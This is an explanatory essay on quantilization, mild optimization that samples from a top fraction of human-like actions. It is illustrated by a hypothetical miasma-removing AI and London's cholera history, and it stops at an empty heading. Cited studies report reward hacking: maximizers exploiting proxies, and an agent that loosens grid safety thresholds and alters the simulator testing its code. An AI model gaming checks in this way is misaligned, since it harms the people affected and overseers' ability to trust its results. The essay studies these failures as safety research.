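# Quantilization as a fallback when an AI's world model and value terms are out of date

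## Value terms that fail and the need for a fallback

Quantilization is a proposed way to make AI systems pursue their goals less extremely. A quantilizer picks at random from the best few per cent of a set of ordinary actions, of the kind people already perform, rather than looking for the single best action. The design is meant for goals that leave out things people care about. Goals can also fail when the agent learns that a word in its goal refers to nothing, or to several different things. The agent then needs some rule to act by until somebody repairs the goal, and quantilization is one candidate.

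Suppose that in 1848 the authorities of a large town put an AI in charge of public health and tell it to rid the town of miasma, the bad air from filth that most doctors then believed caused cholera. The designers do not trust the AI to invent methods, so they give it a list of what sanitary officers do, with a probability for each action: inspect houses, cart away refuse, empty cesspits, flush sewers. The AI favours the actions on the list that remove the most miasma. Some months later, it discovers that a microbe causes cholera and that people swallow it in their drinking water. The miasma it was told to remove does not exist, but its instructions have not changed and it still has to decide what to do next.

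### What the sanitary officers did

The AI is imaginary, but London did fight miasma by flushing its sewers into a river that supplied its drinking water. Until 1815 householders were banned from connecting their drains to the sewers and had to keep their sewage in cesspits. After the ban ended, water closets emptied into the sewers and the sewers into the Thames, where water companies also drew part of the supply they piped to houses. Davenport, Satchell and Shaw-Taylor explain in *Cholera as a ‘sanitary test’ of British cities, 1831–1866* (2018) that miasma theory supported this arrangement because it put removing waste from homes ahead of water quality. Edwin Chadwick, the most influential health reformer of the century, knew that this harmed the rivers, but he thought the damage "almost inappreciable" compared with the illness caused by filth left in crowded districts.

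Under the miasma theory, filth that settled in the sewers was a problem too. The journalist Henry Mayhew, in *London Labour and the London Poor, volume 2* (1851), wrote that leaving it there "decomposing and vitiating the atmosphere of the metropolis" was as bad as not removing it at all. Under the old method, labourers dug the deposit out at night, hauled it up to the street in tubs and carted it off. In one Westminster sewer, the engineers tried a horse-drawn plough but gave it up because the tide sometimes did not recede far enough to let the horse in. Flushing was much easier. Men raked the deposit loose and shut gates across the sewer to hold back the water. When they drew the bolts, the gates flew back and the water swept the deposit out through the mouth of the sewer. One labourer told Mayhew that he and his mates cleaned the open ditches in much the same way, letting the water and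 mud out into the Thames, and a companion added that people drank it.

By February 1849, according to a surveyor's report quoted in Allen's *Cleansing the City* (2008), crews had flushed over 290 miles of sewers and removed about 79,483 cubic yards of deposit, nearly all of it into the Thames. Cholera struck the City of London, the old centre of the capital, that June. Its medical officer, John Simon, pressed for more inspectors, police visits to every house in the poorer areas, cholera wards and a search for early cases, and insisted on constant flushing of the sewers. Clearing away filth reduced the spread of cholera by contact, according to the City of London's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Port of London* (1969), but flushing aggravated the epidemic. After a lull in early August, the disease got into the water. The City lost 82 people in the week ending 18 August and 100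 in the week ending 1 September. Across London, nearly 2,000 people were dying each week by the end of August.

It is hard to say how many of those deaths flushing added. The Thames had been taking London's sewage for decades, and the tide carried it back upstream, so the water would have been foul anyway. There is much less doubt that flushing increased the number of deaths. Davenport and colleagues attribute most of London's large cholera outbreaks between 1831 and 1866 to sewage in the piped water. The four epidemics of those years killed more than 36,000 people, according to Halliday's *Sir Joseph Bazalgette and the Main Drainage of London* (1997).

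The correct theory was already in print. In *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856), the physician John Snow recalled arguing in the summer of 1849 that cholera begins in the gut, where some "morbid matter" multiplies before passing out of the patient to infect others. His later paper, *Drainage and water supply in connexion with the public health* (1858), has figures that help separate the effect of the smell from that of the water. They come from Jacob's Island, a part of Bermondsey where the ditches served as open sewers. Of 865 residents who had only ditch water to drink, 18 died of cholera in the first nine months of 1849, a rate of 208 per 10,000. Among the 6,421 who lived in and around the same ditches but got their water elsewhere, the rate was 147. With only 18 deaths, the higher rate among the drinkers proves little by itself. The second rate is stronger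 evidence against the miasma theory, because rates across the wider Bermondsey districts ran from 142 to 160, so living in the stench had made no visible difference.

### World models and value terms

An agent predicts and evaluates the results of its actions using a world model, the set of things, states and actions with which it thinks about its surroundings. The technical literature often calls this an "ontology", as does *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). De Blanc assumes that designers state the goal as a utility function, a rule that scores each state in the model. A value term is any word or variable in the goal that is meant to refer to something in the world. "Miasma" is the value term in the town's instructions.

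A useful agent has to be able to improve its world model, but its scores were defined for the old one. De Blanc's example is an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. When it learns quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all, so the agent has no obvious way to score anything. De Blanc gives a method for translating the old scores into the new model, but only for certain simple kinds of model.

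Designers could try to avoid this by scoring the agent's own sensor readings, which stay the same whatever theory the agent holds. De Blanc finds that unsatisfactory because people want changes in the outside world, and a reading is only a stand-in for those changes that the agent may learn to manipulate. For example, if the town scored its AI by a smell meter, the AI could get a high score by perfuming the meter.

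Value terms have to refer to things the agent infers, not only to what its sensors detect, and those inferred things may not exist. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on why human values are hard to specify, gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The person wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, but "ghost" refers to nothing, so a helpful AI has no ghosts to please. The essay's general point is that people's values make sense inside their own models of the world and need not make sense outside them. Many terms do still refer to something, such as "tree", which picks out a pattern that even an alien with a very different world model could find.

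In other cases a value term has more than one possible referent. *Ontology identification*, an article on the same problem, describes an AI whose task is to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. Its designers know chemistry but no nuclear physics. Later the AI discovers the nucleus and finds that some carbon atoms have two extra neutrons. Learning more chemistry will not settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, because the answer depends on what is worth wanting. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person after learning which parts of a human mind it has and lacks. Split referents like this one and empty referents are both cases of referent failure.

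Whether "miasma" refers to anything depends on what gave the word its meaning. If it meant a vapour that causes cholera, it refers to nothing. If the designers meant whatever it is about filth that makes people ill, it could refer to several things. One is the stench itself, which is real, though Snow thought it did no material injury. Another is sulphuretted hydrogen, the gas that many of Snow's contemporaries blamed. A third is the microbes in sewage, which reach people mostly through water but also through soiled hands and food. An AI that settles on the stench will flush the sewers harder, whereas one that settles on the microbes will stop flushing them into the drinking supply.

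The diamond AI would probably meet this problem long before any revolution in physics, when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds in its own computations.

### What a fallback has to do

An AI may keep acting even when its goal probably no longer refers to anything real. In the diamond example, suppose the AI cares only about diamonds in which carbon atoms are fundamental, and the evidence now shows that such atoms almost certainly don't exist. Nothing it does in the likely worlds affects its score, so it chooses its actions entirely for the very unlikely case that the old physics is true. The town's AI could likewise keep flushing even if it were nearly sure that there is no miasma, because its actions affect its score only if miasma exists.

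Asking the designers is a natural and often good remedy, but it takes time and can fail. The AI may lose track of what "designer" refers to, because that term also belongs to the old world model. The people it asks may also be wrong. During the cholera epidemic of 1854, Snow traced a cluster of cases to a single pump. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* quotes the Board of Health's eventual reply that it saw "no reason to adopt this belief" in waterborne cholera. Simon did not accept that a living organism causes such diseases until the late 1870s. If an AI had asked these men in 1849 whether to keep flushing the sewers, they would very likely have said yes.

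A fallback is the rule the agent follows while a value term has no settled referent, so the rule can't depend on what that term refers to. "Remove miasma, but gently" fails because the AI no longer knows what it would be removing. The rule should also do little harm, including to things that nobody thought to write into the goal, such as clean drinking water. Usefulness comes second, because a town can tolerate a useless AI for a limited time more easily than a dangerous one. But people are dying of cholera while the AI waits for better instructions, so a fallback that still gets some good work done is better than one that does nothing.

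Quantilization is a form of mild optimization, in which an agent tries to do well by its goal without pushing it to the limit. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, set it out in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designers begin with a base distribution, which gives each action a probability and which they trust because it resembles what people ordinarily do. The agent ranks those actions by a proxy utility, an imperfect score, and then draws at random from a top fraction of the ranking, such as the best tenth, called the quantile. The designers hope that the agent will seldom choose strange and drastic plans, however well they score, because people hardly ever carry them out. MIRI's example of such a plan is lowering cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness first. Taylor also proved a limit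 on how much more harm a quantilizer can be expected to do than actions drawn from the base distribution alone.

This design is attractive for an agent in the town AI's position because its protective part does not depend on the goal. An agent can copy an officer who carts refuse without having any view about what miasma is.

### Two difficulties

The designers described the trusted actions in the old world model. In 1848 "flush the sewer" was one action. In a model that includes microbes it is many, because it matters whether the officer flushes upstream or downstream of a water company's intake, on a rising or a falling tide, and before or during an epidemic. A list compiled by believers in miasma has no separate entries for these, so the AI cannot tell from it how likely an officer was to do each. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* recounts a similar gap in London's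 real statistics on cholera deaths, which covered what miasma theorists thought important, such as the elevation of the land, but not the source of the victims' water until William Farr, who published the figures, added it in 1853. Some of the best actions are barely on the list. The Lambeth Water Company did a great deal for its customers in 1852 by moving its intake upstream, beyond the reach of London's sewers, but that was the company's decision and not part of a sanitary officer's routine.

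A worse problem with the list is that the designers trusted its actions because respectable officers performed them every week, yet one of those actions, flushing, put sewage into the drinking water. A perfect imitation of John Simon would have done the same. In its summary, MIRI warns that quantilization "depends strongly" on how the designers specify the distribution, and a change of world model can reveal that they specified it badly.

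The other difficulty is choosing the quantile. A designer who narrows the choice from the best half of the actions to the best hundredth has to judge that the gain in performance is worth the added risk, and has to estimate both with the utilities available. The sanitary reformers had such estimates. Thomas Lovick, an assistant surveyor of sewers, calculated in figures reprinted by Mayhew that carting cost seven shillings a cubic yard and flushing eightpence, so carting was ten and a half times as expensive for the same amount of filth. If the officers' actions are ranked by miasma removed per pound spent, flushing comes first, and a narrower quantile means more flushing. For the risk, the reformers had Chadwick's opinion that the harm to the rivers was almost nothing. After the discovery, the first estimate measures something nobody wants and the second is badly wrong. The AI may still be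 set to choose from the best one per cent, but the reasons for choosing one per cent, rather than ten or fifty or the whole list, no longer hold.

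## How a quantilizer works and what it guarantees

Let D be the base distribution, U the proxy utility and q the quantile, a number above 0 and at most 1. A quantilizer ranks actions by U, from highest to lowest, and takes actions from the top until their total probability under D reaches q. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to their probabilities under D.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal definition. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Then:

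- Q(a) = D(a)/q for every action above the cut-off
- Q(a) = whatever probability remains, for the action at the cut-off
- Q(a) = 0 for every action below the cut-off

The guarantee is the same however ties at the cut-off are handled. Carey orders the tied actions arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to D.

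Suppose the town's AI has only four actions and ranks them by miasma removed per pound spent. The probabilities under D are made up.

| Action, best score first | D | Quantilizer, q = 0.25 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flush sewers | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| Cart away refuse | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| Empty cesspits | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Inspect houses | 40% | 0% | 0% |

With q at 0.25, the AI has 25 percentage points to fill. Flushing supplies ten and carting the other fifteen, so the AI flushes 40 per cent of the time and carts 60 per cent. With q at 0.1, flushing alone fills the quota, so the AI always flushes. At q = 1, the AI would take each action as often as the officers do. As q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximizer that can choose only among things officers sometimes do.

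### Drawing actions from people

Designers are more likely to have D as a program that imitates people and generates sample actions than as a written list. The discussion under *explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, describes quantilizing with such a program by drawing a number of actions, scoring them all, and picking at random from the best tenth. Taking the single best of N draws, known as best-of-N sampling, is simpler, and one commenter considers it almost as good.

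A parent in that discussion gives the children points for trying new foods, and often has to argue with them about how much an old food must change to count as new. The parent worries that a clever AI could similarly fill the top of the ranking with thousands of trivial variants of one dangerous plan. It can't do this as long as it has no control over the base distribution D. If people follow a plan once in a million times, splitting it into a thousand variants leaves their total probability at one in a million.

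The agent picks at random rather than always taking the action at the 95th percentile because that action might be harmful, and the agent would then take it every time. Random choice stops any single action from becoming much more common than it was among people.

### The limit on hidden cost

The density ratio of an action, Q(a)/D(a), is the agent's probability of taking it divided by its probability under D. For a quantilizer, this ratio is 1/q above the cut-off and 0 below it. At the cut-off it is at most 1/q, because the quantilizer includes only as much of that action's probability under D as it needs to bring the total to q. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore never takes any action more than ten times as often as people do.

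Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, the harm that U leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Let k be the expected hidden cost of an action drawn from D, so that k = Σ D(a)c(a). The expected hidden cost of the quantilizer's action is

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = k/q.

According to MIRI, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly. The proof doesn't use U either, so the limit would hold even if the agent ranked its actions by a worthless score. The designers do need k to be small, because a limit of 100 times a large cost would offer little protection.

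The limit also holds for an agent that works from samples. Suppose it draws 100 actions from D and picks one at random from the best ten. An action a turns up 100 × D(a) times on average, and each appearance has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked. The probability that the agent takes action a is therefore at most 10 × D(a), the same limit as for an exact 0.1-quantilizer. The same reasoning gives a limit of N times k for best-of-N sampling.

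MIRI applies the idea to an old problem with agents that aim only to do well enough. Such an agent might build a maximizer to do its job, since the maximizer would certainly do well enough. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people rarely do. If people hand their work to an untested maximizer once in a million times, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in a hundred thousand times.

### Why no other rule does better

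Other rules could also keep the expected hidden cost below k/q. Taylor proved that none of them gets more proxy utility than a quantilizer.

If a rule P respects the limit for every non-negative cost function with an average of k under D, then P can't take any action more than 1/q times as often as D does. To see why, suppose P takes some action x more often than that. Let c(x) = k/D(x), and let every other action have zero cost. The average cost is then k under D, but under P it is k × P(x)/D(x), which exceeds the limit of k/q.

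Every rule that respects the limit therefore caps the probability of each action at D(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the most proxy utility possible under these caps by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other rule gives some probability to a worse action while a better one is still below its cap, so it would score higher by moving that probability to the better action.

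One commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* regards this theorem as the important part of Taylor's work. Staying close to safe behaviour is a common idea in machine learning, and companies often train language models with a penalty for straying from an earlier version of the model. But the usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the agent's actions, so it can be small even when the agent takes a rare action far more often than people do. Suppose an agent follows D except that, one time in a hundred, it does something people do once in a million times. Its KL divergence is only about 0.08, in natural logarithms, against about 2.3 for a 0.1-quantilizer. Yet it takes the rare action 10,000 times as often as people do, while the quantilizer takes no action more than ten times as often.

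The theorem is for designers who know only the average of the hidden harm under D. Designers who know more can get better results. If the town's authorities had known that the harm came from whatever went into the river, they could have forbidden the AI to put anything there and let it optimize harder elsewhere.

### A thousand actions

Suppose that D makes 1,000 actions equally likely and that exactly one of them has a hidden cost of 1,000. An action drawn from D then costs 1 on average, so k = 1. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the 100 actions with the best scores. If the harmful action is among them, the quantilizer takes it one time in a hundred and the expected cost is 10. If it isn't, the cost is 0. A maximizer always takes the top-scoring action, so its cost is 1,000 if that action is the harmful one.

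The harmful action could easily be at the top, because an action often scores well when the score leaves out the harm it does. Flushing was so much cheaper than carting partly because nobody had to pay for the damage it did to the river.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an everyday version, in which someone picks an apple at random from a large heap containing one rotten apple. The choice is very likely safe even if the person doesn't know whether any particular apple is good. However, how often a quantilizer does harm depends on how the harm is spread across actions. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 actions have a hidden cost of 10 each. The average under D is still 1, but if those 100 have the best scores, the quantilizer does harm every time. Its expected cost is still 10, and the limit allows both cases.

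A smaller q raises the limit on expected cost. At 0.01 the expected cost can reach 100, and at 0.001 the quantilizer is the same as the maximizer. *Embedded Agency* cautions that lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. *MONA* (2025) lists quantilization among the ways to restrain an agent that exploits its reward, but adds that the right amount of restraint is hard to judge when overseers can't detect the exploitation.

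### Quantilization and Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2016 Taylor showed that quantilization is the best protection against a worst-case version of this problem.

In this version, U is an estimate of the true utility V. The estimate is decent for ordinary actions: averaged over D, it overstates V by no more than k. For any particular action it may be wildly wrong. The agent chooses a rule P, and an adversary then chooses the V that makes P do worst while respecting the limit on the average error. The adversary's best move is to load all the error onto the action with the highest density ratio. If that ratio is t, the agent is sure of getting an expected true utility of at least

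(expected U under P) − k × t.

For any given t, the rule with the highest expected U is the quantilizer with q = 1/t, by the argument about caps. So the best rule is the quantilizer whose q maximizes expected U minus k/q. Taylor also allows the agent to do nothing, which has a value of zero, and it should do so if no quantilizer can guarantee more than zero.

Real errors may be less harmful than the adversary's. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews how well the options with the highest proxy scores serve the true goal as the fraction selected shrinks. If very large true values are more common than very large errors, choosing from a smaller fraction keeps improving the results. As large errors become relatively more common, it stops helping and eventually makes the results worse.

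Best-of-N sampling with language models shows the same pattern. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as what happens once further selection lowers the true reward while the proxy reward keeps rising. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N sampling suffers from reward hacking when N is large. It also presents an alternative method, based on pessimism about uncertain scores, that does not get worse as N grows.

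Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that for very capable agents, under certain conditions, a proxy that is safe to maximize must contain an enormous amount of information about what the designers want. The proxy has to identify a great many acceptable outcomes, because the agent can't bring about most of them. For an agent that writes software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. In their example, an agent maintains the code of an electricity grid and gets a better score for fewer outages. It loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator that tests its code. If it had acted at random, it would probably have done little harm, because even getting a change accepted takes some skill.

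The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other, which is too pessimistic. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the amount of information needed is still likely to be prohibitive.

They also prove a more encouraging result, which they name Goldilocks' Law. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy within that limit improves on the agent's uninformed starting point if the agent stays close enough to that starting point. This supports the general approach behind quantilization, but it only proves that a suitable proxy and degree of restraint exist, and designers still have to find them. The proof also relies on a KL penalty to restrain the agent, and this penalty doesn't cap the density ratio at a number the designers choose.

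### When the proxy also leaves out benefits

The k/q limit assumes that everything U leaves out is harm. Carey examined the case where U may also leave out benefits, so each action has a hidden reward that can be positive or negative, and the average hidden reward under D is at least −k.

If no hidden benefit exceeds b, quantilizing still gives the best guarantee, but a weaker one, because the expected hidden loss can now reach k/q + b(1 − q)/q. If 999 of the thousand actions in the earlier example each have a hidden benefit of 1 and the harmful one has a hidden cost of 1,999, the average loss under D is still 1, because the benefits offset most of the harm. But a 0.1-quantilizer with the harmful action in its top 100 now has an expected loss of 19 instead of 10.

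If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of D keeps any guarantee. Every other rule takes some action more often than people do and another less often. The overused action could be very harmful and the neglected one very beneficial, with effects that cancel only under D. Suppose that inspecting houses saves many lives by catching cholera early, and that flushing the sewers kills about as many people. A town whose officers do both loses about as many lives as it saves. The quantilizer with q = 0.25 gives up inspections, because they remove little miasma, and flushes four times as often, so the town loses lives overall.

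This is a serious limitation for an agent with wide powers, because its ordinary-looking actions can have large effects, good or bad. Taylor knew of the problem, and MIRI's summary of the original paper notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

If instead harms have a limit and benefits don't, a maximizer can lose at most the largest possible harm, and it gets the highest proxy score. An imitator's expected loss is at most k. Which of the two has the better guarantee depends on the numbers, and a quantilizer with q below 1 never improves on that guarantee. It ignores the lower part of the ranking, where all the hidden benefits may be, so it can suffer the largest harm just as a maximizer can, and its average proxy score is usually lower than the maximizer's.

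Even when U leaves out only harm, the guarantee fails if the agent gives any chance to an action with zero probability under D, because k doesn't limit the harm from actions people never take. Carey points out that this undermines some obvious alternatives, such as an agent that picks the action with the highest weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to what people do. If the possible actions form a continuum, like the angles of a steering wheel, D gives each exact action zero probability, so an agent that settles on one of them can do unlimited harm.

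### Carey's experiments

Carey also tried quantilization on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that was easy to exploit. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line as fast as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a robot has to stay up and travel forwards, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the ordinary game score, which players can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there. Carey assumed that the designer didn't want that.

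The base distribution came from recordings of people playing 901 games of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. To make a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by proxy score, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to copy them. The quantiles ran from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey compared each quantilizer with a network that copied all the recordings and with an agent that learned to maximize the proxy.

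The maximizers all exploited their proxies. The car parked on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forwards and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. They got high proxy scores but did badly at the real tasks, and the quantilizers beat them in all three games.

The results were much less impressive when compared with plain imitation, although the paper's abstract reports that quantilization "outperforms baselines" on these tasks. Only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper did substantially better than the imitator. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Video Pinball was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied, because trapping the ball could only lower the true score.

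Carey notes that the theory is about exact quantilizers, whereas these were networks trained on a sample of games. Sample size may explain much of the results. The best hundredth of the recordings is about 38 games in Hopper but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, which is very little to learn from. In Video Pinball, lowering q didn't reliably raise the proxy score, so the experiment was hardly a test of the theory. The networks were also small by today's standards. The results are good evidence that maximizing a bad proxy is worse than copying people, but weak evidence about whether quantilizing is better than copying them.

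LessWrong's *Quantilization* still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Some commenters on the introductory post disagree. One thinks a quantilizer shouldn't be hard to make from a language model now, but expects it to perform too poorly to be much use.

### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with a small output?

One objection to quantilizers is that they are nothing new. Choosing one option out of ten takes about 3.3 bits of information, and choosing one out of 1,000 takes about ten. On this view, a q-quantilizer is roughly as powerful as a perfect maximizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits of output. AI safety researchers had already considered restricting what an AI can output and mostly found it an unsatisfactory way to control a very capable AI. By this reasoning, they should be equally dissatisfied with quantilizers.

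If D consists of random strategies written as strings of bits, a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a maximizer limited to short strategies. A strategy that takes n bits to write down makes up about 1/2ⁿ of all random strategies. The top 1/2ⁿ of D therefore consists of the best n-bit strategy or better ones, so a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ does about as well as that strategy or better. Conversely, a maximizer can agree with its users on a long numbered list of random strategies. One of roughly the first 2ⁿ entries is probably good enough to be in the quantilizer's top fraction, and the maximizer needs only about n bits to give its number.

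The usual reply is that D shouldn't consist of random strategies. Nearly all random instructions to a coffee-making robot just make it twitch, so a quantilizer would need an extremely small q to get any coffee, and selecting that narrowly would take enough bits to specify something dangerous. If D instead comes from people who steer the robot with a joystick and make coffee about half the time, choosing from the best quarter of their attempts gives better results than the people get and takes only two bits.

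*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proves an exact version of this reply for a related method, which combines several AI models when some of them may be malicious and nobody knows which. In each round, the algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and is more likely to accept it if the other models could easily have produced it too. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it gives no answer. For any kind of unsafe output, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where the user sets s in advance.

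This has the same form as the k/q limit. Kalai and colleagues also work out how much influence the malicious models have. The result is the same as if the safe models had produced R outputs by themselves and the malicious ones had only helped choose which one to use, if any. That choice has R + 1 options, or about log₂(R + 1) bits.

An agent that takes the best of ten human-like actions is in a similar position. People, or a program that imitates them, supply the ten actions, and the AI only picks one. The objection is therefore right that the AI contributes little, but this is a reason to trust a quantilizer more for a single decision. The reason is weaker over thousands of decisions, because the AI's small contributions add up.

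A small contribution can still do harm if D contains harmful actions. Ten draws from the officers in the table would include flushing at least once about 65 per cent of the time, and an AI that ranks actions by miasma removed would choose flushing whenever it was among the ten.

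## What the guarantee still covers after the world model changes

The k/q limit still holds after the town's AI learns there is no miasma. It applies to the harm that actions really do, whatever anyone believes about them, and it is the same whether the AI ranks actions by miasma removed, by microbes removed or alphabetically.

The best argument for quantilization as a fallback is that its guarantee can still hold after the world model changes. This argument works best when D covers concrete outputs such as keystrokes or motor commands, because these stay the same when the world model changes. If the designers have recorded how often people type each sequence of keys, the discovery that cholera is waterborne changes which sequences rank highest, but not those frequencies or the harm that each sequence does.

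Language models already supply base distributions of this kind, over pieces of text. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-N sampling can return only outputs that the original model produced, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces it and on the number of draws. Suppose a language model writes the town's work orders, and one order in a million is disastrous. About one in 10,000 batches of 100 draws then contains a disastrous order. Even if a change of belief makes disastrous orders score highest, the agent issues one no more often than that. This limit holds only if the number of draws is fixed, because more draws make a disastrous order more likely.

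Quantilization has also been used as a defence against faulty world models. Carey mentions that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch arrived at it independently in 2017, while working on planning with a learned world model. They scored each plan by the model's estimate of how well it would go, so a plan could score well merely because the model was wrong about it. They did not analyse in much detail why the method works.

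The drawback of very concrete outputs is that good ones may be rare. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post about methods between imitation and maximization, gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not the way a person does. If it learns to imitate how people fill in the grid, the imitation will usually contain mistakes, and a quantilizer that draws from it will seldom solve the puzzle unless q is very small. If the imitation has an independent 90% chance of getting each of 50 empty squares right, it completes the grid correctly about once in 194 attempts. To succeed every time, a quantilizer would need a q of about 0.005, which raises its limit to nearly 200 times k.

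An AI that imitated sanitary officers one muscle movement at a time would have similar trouble opening a sewer gate. Designers will therefore be tempted to define D over larger actions, such as "flush the drains", which depend on a world model for their meaning.

### What can go out of date

A quantilizer may depend on the old world model for its list of actions, its description of the situation, and the designers' belief that k is small, and any one of these can fail without the others.

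People do different things in different circumstances, so D has to give the probability of each action in the circumstances at hand. Suppose men are working in the sewer on one occasion in ten, and officers flush on a fifth of all occasions but never while men are below. The designers, who think in terms of miasma, describe each occasion only by how bad the smell is. If the smell is no guide to whether men are below, an AI that copies these records will flush on about a fifth of the occasions when they are. The officers never do that, so the harm the AI causes isn't limited to any multiple of the harm they cause. This can happen even at q = 1, when the AI is supposed to be a pure imitator.

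Designers can reduce this risk by recording the information the officer had, such as photographs and written orders, instead of a summary in the AI's own terms. With a language model, the description of the situation is the prompt. If the agent writes the prompt from its current beliefs, a new theory of disease changes the prompt and therefore D. D can also change if one neural network supplies both the base distribution and the agent's beliefs, because training it on facts about microbes may alter the probabilities it assigns to actions. The argument from concrete outputs requires D to stay fixed while the agent learns.

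The designers can be wrong that k is small even if they have described every action and situation perfectly. The discovery that cholera is waterborne changes what they should believe about k but not k itself, because the officers were doing just as much harm before anyone knew. If the designers put k at 0.02 and it is really 2, a 0.5-quantilizer has a limit of 4 where they expected 0.04.

Carey justifies the assumption about k by comparing the designer to a teacher. A good teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but then has to demonstrate it properly. This is reasonable for things that people do without thinking to mention them, like not knocking over the furniture, but much less reasonable for dangers the teacher has never heard of. The sanitary officers, for example, left clean drinking water out of both their instructions and their demonstrations because they didn't know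 of the danger.

Some referent failures cast no doubt on k. When the diamond AI discovers carbon-14, for example, it has no particular reason to think the people it imitates have been doing harm. A long record of good results can also be evidence that k is small, even without a theory, because people tend to notice when a practice is killing them. That evidence is weaker when the harm falls on people downstream and everyone already has another explanation for it, as Londoners did.

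### One old action and a hundred new ones

The list of actions can go out of date because it lacks useful new actions, or because one entry covers actions with very different effects. D assigns a missing action zero probability, and there is no limit on the harm. The second problem is harder to notice.

Suppose "flush the drains" is a single entry with a probability of 0.2 under D. In the new world model it splits into 100 variants that differ in place, hour and tide. People perform them equally often, so each has a probability of 0.002. One variant sends sewage into a water company's intake and has a hidden cost of 1,000. If nothing else has any hidden cost, k is 0.002 × 1,000 = 2, and the limit for a 0.5-quantilizer is 4.

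Flushing still ranks first, so the quantilizer flushes with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The old list doesn't determine which variant the quantilizer performs, and the expected cost depends on how it chooses. The table assumes the bad variant has the best proxy score.

| How the agent chooses the variant | Probability of the bad variant | Density ratio | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As people do | 0.004 | 2 | 4 |
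| At random from the ten with the best scores | 0.04 | 20 | 40 |
| Always the one with the best score | 0.4 | 200 | 400 |

The density ratio of a variant is the ratio for flushing as a whole, which is 2, multiplied by the ratio for that variant among flushes, which is 1 in the first row, 10 in the second and 100 in the third. An agent that draws variants as people do is exactly at the old limit. That limit restricts only the first factor, so an agent that always takes the variant with the best score exceeds the limit a hundredfold.

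The bad variant could easily have the best score, because a flush that shifts an unusual amount of filth also puts an unusual amount into the river. This did not matter much under the old world model, because the AI did not distinguish the variants and so could not prefer the bad one. With a better world model it can, so learning more about the world makes this agent more dangerous.

Designers who check the agent against the old list will not notice anything wrong, because people flush 20 per cent of the time and the agent flushes 40 per cent, which gives the expected ratio of 2 for q = 0.5. The mistake is particularly easy to make with a two-part agent, in which a quantilizer decides what to do and a planner works out how to do it. If the planner is a maximizer, the whole agent is a maximizer in every respect that the old list omits.

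The old limit still covers costs that are the same for every variant of an action. The agent's choice between variants doesn't affect these costs, so their expected value stays within k/q. These are the costs that the old world model can express. They might include the smell in the street while the crew has the sewer open, but not anything that depends on the position of an intake.

Protecting one part of the world more strictly than the rest does not avoid the difficulty, because the designers may choose the wrong part. In targeted-impact quantilization, a version MIRI describes, the designers specify a domain where the agent must have little impact and allow it more freedom elsewhere. Designers in 1848 would probably have specified the air, because the prevailing theory at the time was that bad air caused disease.

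The limit of 4 also holds if the agent ranks the hundred variants as separate actions, provided each enters the list with its proper probability of 0.002. The bad variant then has a probability of at most 0.004, however well it scores. But the designers need to know how often people perform each variant, and their records may not distinguish between the variants.

### Why a coarse check can miss a dangerous action

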